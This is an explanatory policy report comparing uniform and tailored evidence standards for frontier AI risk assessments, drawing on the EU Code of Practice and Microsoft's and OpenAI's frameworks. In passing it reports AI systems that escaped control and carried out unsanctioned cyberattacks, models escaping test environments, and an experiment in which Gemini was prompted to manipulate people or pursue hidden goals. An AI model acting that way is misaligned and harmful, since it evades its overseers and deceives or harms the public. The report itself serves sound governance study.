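# Whether to apply one standard of evidence to every AI risk domain: the institutional arguments

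## What a single standard of evidence would mean

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. They test separately for each class of harm, or risk domain, such as biological weapons, cyber offence, loss of human control over AI systems and harmful manipulation of people. The results influence whether the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or holds the model back, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require developers to document how they make these decisions. The tests are seldom conclusive, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and whether the same amount is enough in every domain.

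Suppose a developer tests a model equally thoroughly in biology and cyber, and concludes in each domain that there is a 10 per cent chance the model has the dangerous capability. Consistency suggests that equal evidence should lead to equal findings. But if a mistake about biology could contribute to an epidemic, while a mistake about cyber would more often cause repairable damage, a 10 per cent chance may be far too high in biology but tolerable in cyber.

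*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave two models the same rating, High, the first on suspicion and the second on a demonstrated result. High is a risk tier, a described level of capability in one domain that triggers set safeguards when a model reaches it. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in the biological and chemical domain as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. In April 2026 it rated GPT-5.5 High in cyber after tests in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts.

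### What a standard fixes

A false negative occurs when a developer judges a model safe in a domain although the model has the dangerous capability, and a false positive occurs when the developer judges a model dangerous although it lacks the capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, notes that missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running additional tests. That is surely right about tests, but a false positive can also keep a useful model from people who need it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from a Washington research institute, gives an example from cyber defence. After an intrusion in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

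The burden of proof determines which claim somebody has to show. If the burden is to rule a capability in, a model counts as safe until tests demonstrate the danger, and if the burden is to rule it out, the model counts as dangerous until tests demonstrate that the capability is absent. This choice matters because *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains part of the difficulty using likelihood ratios, the factor by which a result should multiply the odds of a hypothesis. When harmful outputs are rare, a harmful finding that testers can reproduce has a ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the tests' false-alarm rate. If ε is 5 per cent, the odds of danger go up twentyfold. A clean result has a ratio close to 1 however many trials the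 testers run, since a dangerous model would probably have produced a clean result too. When harmful outputs are common, their absence is useful evidence. Requiring testers to rule danger out will therefore class some harmless models as dangerous, while requiring them to rule it in will let some dangerous models through.

People who ask for a high standard of evidence often disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes seventeen researchers who argue that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt strong measures, which puts the burden on whoever alleges the risk. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that developers supply evidence that their models are safe and that a government body review it.

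Besides the burden, a standard can fix evidence rules, a confidence level and a harm threshold. Evidence rules cover which tests a developer needs, who runs them, how well they must be done and how the developer reports them. The confidence level is how sure the assessor must be before a finding counts as established. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), on structured arguments that a system is safe, recommends reporting this level and the main sources of remaining doubt to whoever decides on deployment. Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four such levels for AI companies. The harm threshold is how much harm, or how strong a capability, the finding is about. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, concern catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise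 as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Assessors may also add a safety margin, an allowance for error, before they accept a risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers doing so when direct evidence is scarce and they must rely on expert judgement.

Two people who both favour "one standard" may want different things. A legislator might want safeguards to begin at the same level of harm in every domain, say 50 deaths or a billion dollars, but not mind if assessors act on weaker evidence in biology than in cyber. An auditor might want every finding to rest on the same quality of testing and the same degree of confidence, but not mind if safeguards begin at a lower level of harm in biology. Each could accuse the other of having a double standard. In the case of GPT-5, the legislator could accept OpenAI's precautionary rating in biology,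 while the auditor would ask whether OpenAI would have rated a model High in cyber on equally inconclusive evidence.

The published proposals also disagree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that every company state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain. It adds that these maximums may be the same, so it permits the legislator's kind of uniformity but doesn't require it. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum and a shared way of measuring for all companies, but their approach is much less uniform across domains. They estimate expected harm for cyber, and they try to do the same for biology but find too little public evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they don't use expected harm and instead look for a break in the pace of AI progress.

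The rest of this report concerns the auditor's version. A uniform standard applies the same burden of proof, evidence rules and confidence level in every domain, though the harm threshold may differ. Tailored standards set the burden, evidence rules or confidence level separately for each domain, according to the consequences of error. A regulator with a uniform standard can require safeguards at a lower level of capability in biology than in other domains, but it cannot act on weaker evidence there.

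### The argument for tailoring

The idea that we should require stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious is much older than AI. Philosophers call it the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner, who gave it a well-known form in 1953, pointed out that we want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, put the idea into a general rule for classifying things by computer: choose the label with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) works the rule out for two labels, and it carries over directly to verdicts on AI models. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. Calling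 the model safe then has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Calling it dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The verdict "dangerous" is cheaper whenever p exceeds the threshold

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose that a false negative is 99 times as bad as a false positive in biology, and 4 times as bad in cyber. These ratios are invented for illustration. They give a threshold of 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent, in biology and 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, in cyber. The model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous in each domain is therefore above the threshold in biology but below it in cyber.

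| Domain | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold t | Expected cost of "safe" at p = 10% | Expected cost of "dangerous" at p = 10% | Cheaper verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 | 99 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.9 | Dangerous |
| Cyber | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 | Safe |

Any single threshold gives this model the same verdict in both domains, so one verdict is wrong. If the developer uses 20 per cent everywhere, it calls the model safe in biology, with an expected loss of 9.9 instead of 0.9. If it uses 1 per cent everywhere, it restricts the model in cyber, with an expected loss of 0.9 instead of 0.4. On these numbers, a uniformly strict threshold adds much less expected loss than a uniformly lax one, but this depends on a false positive causing the same loss in both domains, which it may well not.

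This is the strongest case for tailoring. The threshold depends only on the *ratio* of the harms from the two errors, not on how frightening biology is. If both errors became ten times as harmful, the threshold would stay the same, and if wrongly restricting a biology model set back a good deal of medical research, it would rise. The formula sets the burden of proof as well as the confidence level. If t is 1 per cent, somebody has to be at least 99 per cent sure that the capability is absent before calling the model safe, whereas 80 per cent is enough if t is 20 per cent.

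Legal theorists use the same algebra. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare present it as "Kaplan's formula", under which a court should convict if the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + Dg/Di). Here Dg measures how bad it is to let a guilty defendant go free, and Di how bad it is to punish someone who did nothing wrong. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by Di gives Di/(Di + Dg), which is the formula for t in different notation.

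Another argument for tailoring the evidence rules is that the same kind of test can be more informative in one domain than in another. A cyber test can run a full simulated attack, but much of the difficulty in biology is in materials and laboratory work, which a written test does not measure. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing multistage work. A rule that accepted written answers in every domain would therefore be much weaker in biology. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* would judge each demand on a developer separately, by three conditions: the evaluation should provide meaningful information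 about the risk, no less burdensome evaluation should do as well, and the information should justify the burden. Different tests could easily meet those conditions in different domains.

The weak point of the formula is p. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when the probability estimates are badly calibrated, and that the traditional method requires a verdict on every case. Both warnings apply here. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the assessor must distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance, and must do so in biology, where Anterola and colleagues could not find enough evidence to give any number.

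Another reply is that assessors should not set thresholds at all. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, defends two old objections to Rudner's argument. Jeffrey held that a scientist's task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Levi held that the argument confuses decisions about what to believe with decisions about how to act. Applied to AI models, this suggests that assessors should estimate probabilities by the same rules in every domain, and that a regulator should decide, for each domain, what probability warrants action. This arrangement still counts as tailored, since the confidence level varies. But it gives supporters of a single standard much of what they want, and it narrows the dispute to whether the threshold for action should vary.

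### Four reasons for one standard

No published work seems to make the whole case for using one standard of evidence across domains. The case here combines separate arguments, most of them about differences between companies. Whether they also apply to differences between domains is part of what needs testing.

The first reason is legibility, because regulators can read and compare findings more easily when all of them have met the same standard of proof. Anterola and colleagues use Anthropic's Mythos Preview to show how hard comparison is at present. In April 2026 the model completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, against two for GPT-5.5, but it triggered no safeguards protocol because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that company frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and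 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how outsiders could compare and interpret the criteria developers use to accept risks. The legibility argument would be weaker if regulators could follow tailored standards just as well, provided each one stated its burden and confidence level openly, or if the same wording turned out to cover very different amounts of proof.

Another reason for a single standard is that it resists reclassification, which means moving a risk or finding into a category with a weaker standard, or out of all categories, whether in good faith or to avoid the standard. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect firms to aim for the less regulated categories of the EU's AI Act, much as Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck and so escaped the stricter environmental rules for passenger cars. *From Linear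 Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly warns that firms may split up or rebrand systems to stay under regulatory thresholds. If every domain requires the same proof, moving a risk from one domain to another does not reduce the proof required. Under tailored standards, enough successful relabelling would mean that tailoring does more harm than good. Yew and colleagues concede that there was then little documentation of such behaviour under the Act. This reason would look weak if developers continued to face different standards and findings did not drift towards the weaker ones. It would also look weak if developers mostly escaped by dropping risks from their lists, since a uniform standard covers only the risks that are listed.

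Uniformity should also make audits more consistent. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessments of AI companies vary substantially in scope, access and rigour, and that evaluators typically work under custom, confidential contracts. With one burden of proof and one confidence level, an auditor could apply the same standard in biology and cyber, and a second auditor could check the result. Two findings would count against this argument: a profession that applies graded standards reliably, or a uniform standard under which competent auditors reach different verdicts on the same file.

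The last reason is that there is a precedent. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, already applies one procedure to four risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If one set of rules can cover risks this different, a uniform standard is at least workable. The precedent would be much weaker if the code prescribed the same steps for all four risks but let each company decide how sure it has to be about each one.

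## The EU Code of Practice: four risks under one procedure

The European code's value as a precedent for a uniform standard depends on its wording. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies should assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

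### One risk from start to finish

The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, each with its own numbered measures. It is easiest to follow a single risk through them, say cyber offence. Under Measure 2.1 a company identifies its model's systemic risks in two ways. It makes its own list of possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. It must then add the four risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever its own analysis suggests:

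- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where the model helps to bring about an attack or accident, for example by making weapons easier for malicious people to develop;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, where the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
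- harmful manipulation, where the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A company therefore cannot skip cyber offence just because its model is probably poor at hacking. Under Measure 2.2 it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to find flaws in a hospital's software. It also gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, and uses this to design its tests.

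Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 set the rules for the tests. A test must be internally valid, meaning its result is accurate within the test, and externally valid, meaning the result is a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce it. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools that the attackers in the scenario would have. If the gang could connect the model to hacking software, the testers must do so too.

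The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). It decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers that it has defined itself, allowing for a safety margin (Measure 4.1). If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take steps such as holding back or restricting the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment (Measure 4.2).

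Finally, the company writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, what safety margin the company used, what foreseeable changes would undermine the explanation, and how the company reached its decision. Under Measure 7.3, it must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can interpret the results itself.

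### What the four risks have in common

For each listed risk, Samwald and colleagues require measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Without an unreached tier, a company would have no set point at which to do more. A company may use other criteria for risks it finds itself if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four listed risks, even if one of them, such as manipulation, is awkward to measure.

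This makes reclassification harder. A company that signs the Code cannot drop manipulation from its list the way OpenAI dropped persuasion under its own framework. But it can still argue that a particular harm falls outside the definition of manipulation. For example, a chatbot that makes individual users emotionally dependent does not obviously target a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker, as the definition requires. The company might instead treat this as a risk to public mental health, which the Code mentions as an example but does not include among the four risks. It could then decide for itself whether the risk was systemic, and might be able to use criteria other than tiers.

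The burden of proof is the same for all four risks. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so a company that cannot reach a conclusion has to wait. The company must rule out unacceptable risk, not the capability itself. It may release a model that has reached a high tier in cyber if it can show that its safeguards are good enough.

Most of the evidence rules are also the same for every listed risk. The requirements of validity, reproducibility and full effort apply to all of them, and the drafters suggest at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must test the model for each risk alongside the company's own staff, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model on that risk, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. In the second case,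 the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exceptions are worded the same for each risk, but their effects could easily differ. Where few people know how to test for a risk, a company is more likely to search for a qualified tester and find none. To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on all relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other reason to think it riskier. In a domain with only two good benchmarks, only two scores can reveal a difference. The earlier model may also have had little scrutiny, since a company can use any model that was already on the market when the Code appeared, provided it knows enough about that model and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

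### What a company can decide risk by risk

The most important difference is in the safety margin, which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Suppose that in both biology and cyber, a company sets a tier at solving 60 per cent of the test tasks, and a new model solves 50 per cent. With a margin of 20 points in biology and 5 in cyber, the company would act at 40 per cent in biology and 55 per cent in cyber. It would therefore count the model as having reached the tier in biology but not in cyber. In effect, it would need less evidence to call a model dangerous in biology than in cyber.

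The larger margin would breach a uniform standard if it amounts to acting on weaker evidence, but not if it amounts to a lower harm threshold. One cannot tell which from the decisions alone, because a tier at 40 per cent with no margin leads to the same decisions as a tier at 60 per cent with a margin of 20 points. But Measure 7.2 requires details of the margin, so the AI Office can in principle distinguish a lower tier from a greater allowance for error.

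The Code probably calls for different margins, rather than merely permitting them. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. On the most natural reading, a possible epidemic requires a larger margin than a possible data breach. The margin must also allow for uncertainty, including the chance that tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, that its capabilities improve after the assessment, or that people get around its safeguards. These uncertainties could well be larger in one domain than in another.

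Under Measure 3.4, a company may also express an estimate as a word such as "moderate", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a numerical range for both the probability and the damage in euros. It could therefore describe its biology risk in words and its cyber risk in numbers. That might be the honest choice, given how little public evidence Anterola and colleagues found in biology, but a regulator could not then compare the two estimates to see which is larger.

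Recital (c), one of the statements of principle at the start of the chapter, adds that scrutiny, particularly the level of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the risk. The glossary also allows for companies demonstrating the validity of tests differently for different risks. These are modest departures from uniformity, because an auditor can still insist on the same quality of testing everywhere while accepting a simulated network attack as good evidence for cyber risks and a laboratory trial for biological ones.

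The Code does not specify how sure a company must be that a risk is acceptable. One company could require 99 per cent confidence in every domain and another 80 per cent, while a third could require 99 per cent in biology and 80 per cent in cyber. All three could complete a report with the same headings. The AI Office might object that one of the margins was not appropriate, but it could not cite a required figure from the Code.

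The drafters did set a common level of evidence, at least in words, for a different purpose. Under Measure 9.3 a company must report a serious incident if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. These words are the same for every kind of harm, and only the deadline for the first report changes:

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
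|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

This is close to what supporters of a uniform standard want, since the required evidence stays constant while the response varies. (The deadlines do not simply follow severity, as a company has longer to report a death than a cyber breach.) Doing the same for the acceptance decision would be harder. A company that reports an incident by mistake has to do some paperwork and may be embarrassed, but one that holds back a harmless model may lose a product, so there is more reason to argue about the right level of evidence.

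### "Conclusively ruled out" and the precautionary principle

Neither of two other recitals supplies the missing confidence level. Recital (a) states that companies will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method allows them to conclude that systemic risk is "conclusively ruled out". That phrase concerns the choice of method and doesn't require a company to conclusively rule out a risk before it releases a model. For example, a simple quiz may be enough for a weak model that gets every answer wrong. If the model does fairly well, the company has to use better tests, but the recital sets no level of certainty for the conclusion it draws from them.

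Still, the phrase sets the same very demanding standard in every domain for one decision, whether to stop at a low-effort test. If the Singapore Consensus is right that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, few of the most capable models are likely to meet that standard.

Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. On that basis, companies should consider current trends in adoption and research when they *identify* risks. This could add risks to a company's list, but it does not set how much evidence the company needs when it later decides whether a risk is acceptable. The recital therefore does not directly support acting on weaker evidence in biology, though someone who favours tailoring might cite it for that purpose.

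The principle would fit poorly with the case for tailoring anyway, because the formula depends on how harmful the two errors are, whereas the recital gives special weight to poorly understood risks. Manipulation may be harder to measure than cyber offence without being more harmful. In that case, a rule that lowered the standard wherever data were scarce would restrict manipulation research more than the harm from the two errors could justify.

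The Code's list of four risks therefore only partly supports a uniform standard. It is good evidence that regulators can write one burden of proof and one broad set of testing rules for risks as different as nuclear weapons and mass persuasion. But it is not a precedent for a single confidence level, because each company chooses its own and the Code's wording on margins somewhat favours tailoring them to each risk. This considerably weakens the argument from precedent, one of the four reasons for a single standard.

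### Can the AI Office compare the results?

The argument from legibility is easier to test now that the AI Office can demand the reports and question them. Until 2 August 2026, it could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. In March, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

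Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, sets out the powers the Office has held since August. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. The Commission can go further in extreme cases. A spokesperson said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

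The Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted information on cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models also received questions on Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce such risks. Mätzler infers that the Office now expects companies to have drafted their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

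A common format ought to help the officials who read the companies' reports. The Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). An official who has learned to find the tiers, margin and external test results for biology knows where to look for them in cyber, and in another company's report.

Outside organisations already use the Code in this way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the Code's measures on decision-making. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a template for a company framework that draws mainly on the Safety and Security chapter. Both suggest that a shared procedure makes documents easier to compare, although they are stronger evidence of this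 for companies than for risks.

Martino Lena argues that because companies set many of the criteria themselves, the Office has to enforce the Act against definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. The Code requires a company to justify its criteria for accepting risk, but leaves it room to decide what an adequate justification is. Many of the decisions involved look technical, but better science could not settle them.

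OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra is one example. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task during a capability test, the testers cannot tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which makes false negatives less likely and false positives more likely. Martino Lena thinks this choice is defensible, but OpenAI does not identify it in the report as a choice about which error to prefer. Another company could count refusals as failures, report a much lower score and describe its test in similar terms.

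The Code offers some protection against that problem. Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. Measure 10.1 also requires companies to record their key decisions and explain them if the Office asks. But the Office has to know which decisions to ask about, and two companies may record them in quite different ways.

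Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a taxonomy of the steps at which such judgements are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Companies would have to state what they decided at each step and on what principle. They could still decide as they liked, because Martino Lena considers it too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology is changing quickly. The Office could then see which positions are common, which companies are outliers and why.

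An entry for refusals in the taxonomy, for instance, would show whether a company counts them as successes in biology but as failures in cyber. Another could record how sure the company had to be in each domain. These entries would help anyone who wanted to enforce a uniform standard, but they would help its opponents more, because legibility would no longer be much of a reason to prefer uniformity. The taxonomy would also be easier to adopt than a uniform standard, since nobody would have to agree on the right level of certainty first.

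dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Such attacks are hard to place in a taxonomy. They belong under cyber offence because of what the systems did, but also under loss of control because nobody had told the systems to do it. If one of these risks required weaker evidence, a company would have a reason to classify an attack under that risk. The Code removes most of this incentive by requiring tiers, the same quality of tests and the same kind of justification for both risks, though a company could still choose a smaller margin for one of them.

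The Code's four risk headings do not help if the AI Act does not cover the event. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Code's principles extend risk assessment to development before a model reaches the market, but the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's scope.

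### The case for asking less in some domains

Irregular's paper on proportionality starts from the burden on the company. It sets three conditions: the results must be informative, there must be no lighter alternative, and the information must be worth the burden. Applied strictly, these conditions would often lead to different demands for the four listed risks. A month of external testing might be well worth it for cyber risks, where testers can watch a model attack a realistic network, but for manipulation it might reveal little about whether the model could sway an election.

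Much of this is already in the Code. Something that is "suitable and necessary", as the glossary requires, would usually meet the first two conditions, and recital (c) comes close to the third. The Code also allows for false positives in one place, recital (f), which encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical capabilities. So a company could reasonably object to a demand for identical tests in all four domains and cite the Code in support.

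The objection is about how much testing a company should do, which is separate from how sure it should be at the end. A regulator could accept a two-day test in one domain, insist on a two-month trial in another, and still require 95 per cent confidence in both. If the short test did not provide that confidence, the company would have to test further or add safeguards. Proportionality is therefore a good argument against identical tests, but it is an argument against a common confidence level only where reaching that level would cost far more than the extra certainty was worth.

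Applying the first condition to each domain separately could also leave the least understood risk with the least scrutiny. If no existing test of manipulation is very informative, a regulator would have no grounds to require one, and companies would have little reason to develop a better one. A fixed list of risks at least requires companies to try to assess manipulation.

### Microsoft's five capabilities

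Company documents offer some evidence that the list has this effect. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set capability thresholds in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracked five capabilities. Its change log shows that Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation in an update that followed the completion of the EU Code, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. The log does not show how much each of the three influenced the update, but the two additions are the two risks on the Code's list that the 2025 version lacked.

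Microsoft rates all five capabilities on one scale from low to critical. It first screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. Models that show frontier capabilities then get a deeper assessment, and the company documents its methods, assumptions and uncertainties in a consistent form. A high or critical rating in any domain leads to further review and safeguards, and Microsoft has committed to pausing development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

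The deeper assessment is supposed to provide "strong confidence" about whether a model has each capability, and at what level. Microsoft goes further than the Code here by applying one confidence level, at least in words, to all five domains. But it does not define "strong", so an assessor could demand more certainty in biology than in cyber and still comply with the text.

The thresholds differ a good deal between domains. In the weapons domain, a model rates as high if it gives "meaningful uplift", or real additional help, to someone with a general scientific education who wants to develop and deliver a known threat. In autonomy, a model can reach the same rating by completing a range of tasks that would take a person several days. A uniform standard of evidence allows such differences in the harm threshold. But "meaningful uplift" is hard to measure, and Microsoft says it prefers qualitative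 thresholds because they are flexible. That preference fits poorly with the Code's requirement of measurable tiers.

Microsoft has published no thresholds for loss of control or manipulation. It says it is still researching how to evaluate these risks before deployment and how to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Code requires measurable tiers for both. A company may need more than a year to develop them, and listing the risks without thresholds is better than leaving them out. But until the thresholds exist, an assessor cannot have strong confidence, or any confidence, that a model falls below them.

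## OpenAI and persuasion: a risk category removed and restored

OpenAI began tracking a risk much like harmful manipulation in 2023, well before the EU Code existed. It called the risk persuasion, dropped it in April 2025, and returned to it in May 2026 under the EU's name for it. OpenAI removed the category by applying the same entry conditions to every risk, so the case is a good test of whether a uniform standard prevents reclassification.

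### From 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, explained how the company would watch for catastrophic risks in its models. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

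OpenAI rated persuasion by comparing models with human persuaders. A model rated low if its content was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and medium if it matched typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source. A high rating meant the model matched a "country-wide change agent", with dramatic effects on elections, and a critical rating meant it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every category once safeguards were in place.

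By April 2025 OpenAI's recent models had reached a medium rating for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. On 15 April the company published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats and parts of the old autonomy category to a new list of "research categories", which it would study without yet setting thresholds. It also dropped the low and medium ratings in every domain, because they had played no part in its decisions.

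OpenAI put persuasion on neither list. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Two of the research categories kept parts of the old category. Long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, and undermining safeguards includes deception. But OpenAI no longer rated a model's ability to change public opinion.

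The EU published its Code in July 2025, with harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May 2026, covers the same four risks. This restored persuasion only in part, because OpenAI did not put it back into the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) announced the new document as a response to legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI may yet add persuasion back there, since it was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

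### Five conditions for tracking a risk

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
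4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of, say, 2021, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, but it did not publish a verdict on each condition.

Persuasion probably meets OpenAI's first criterion. If a hostile government used a model during an epidemic to hold millions of private conversations and talk people out of vaccination, thousands could die. This path to harm is longer than the one from a pathogen to its victims, since each person still has to make a decision, but OpenAI requires only a path that someone can identify.

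Whether persuasion can be measured is harder to judge, and the best evidence came later. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while a control group instead read cards that favoured one side. The researchers told some copies of the model to use particular manipulative techniques, and gave others a hidden goal but told them not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants rated their belief again and decided whether to act on it, including with money.

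The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by topic and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success, so a developer cannot infer the danger just by counting such techniques in transcripts.

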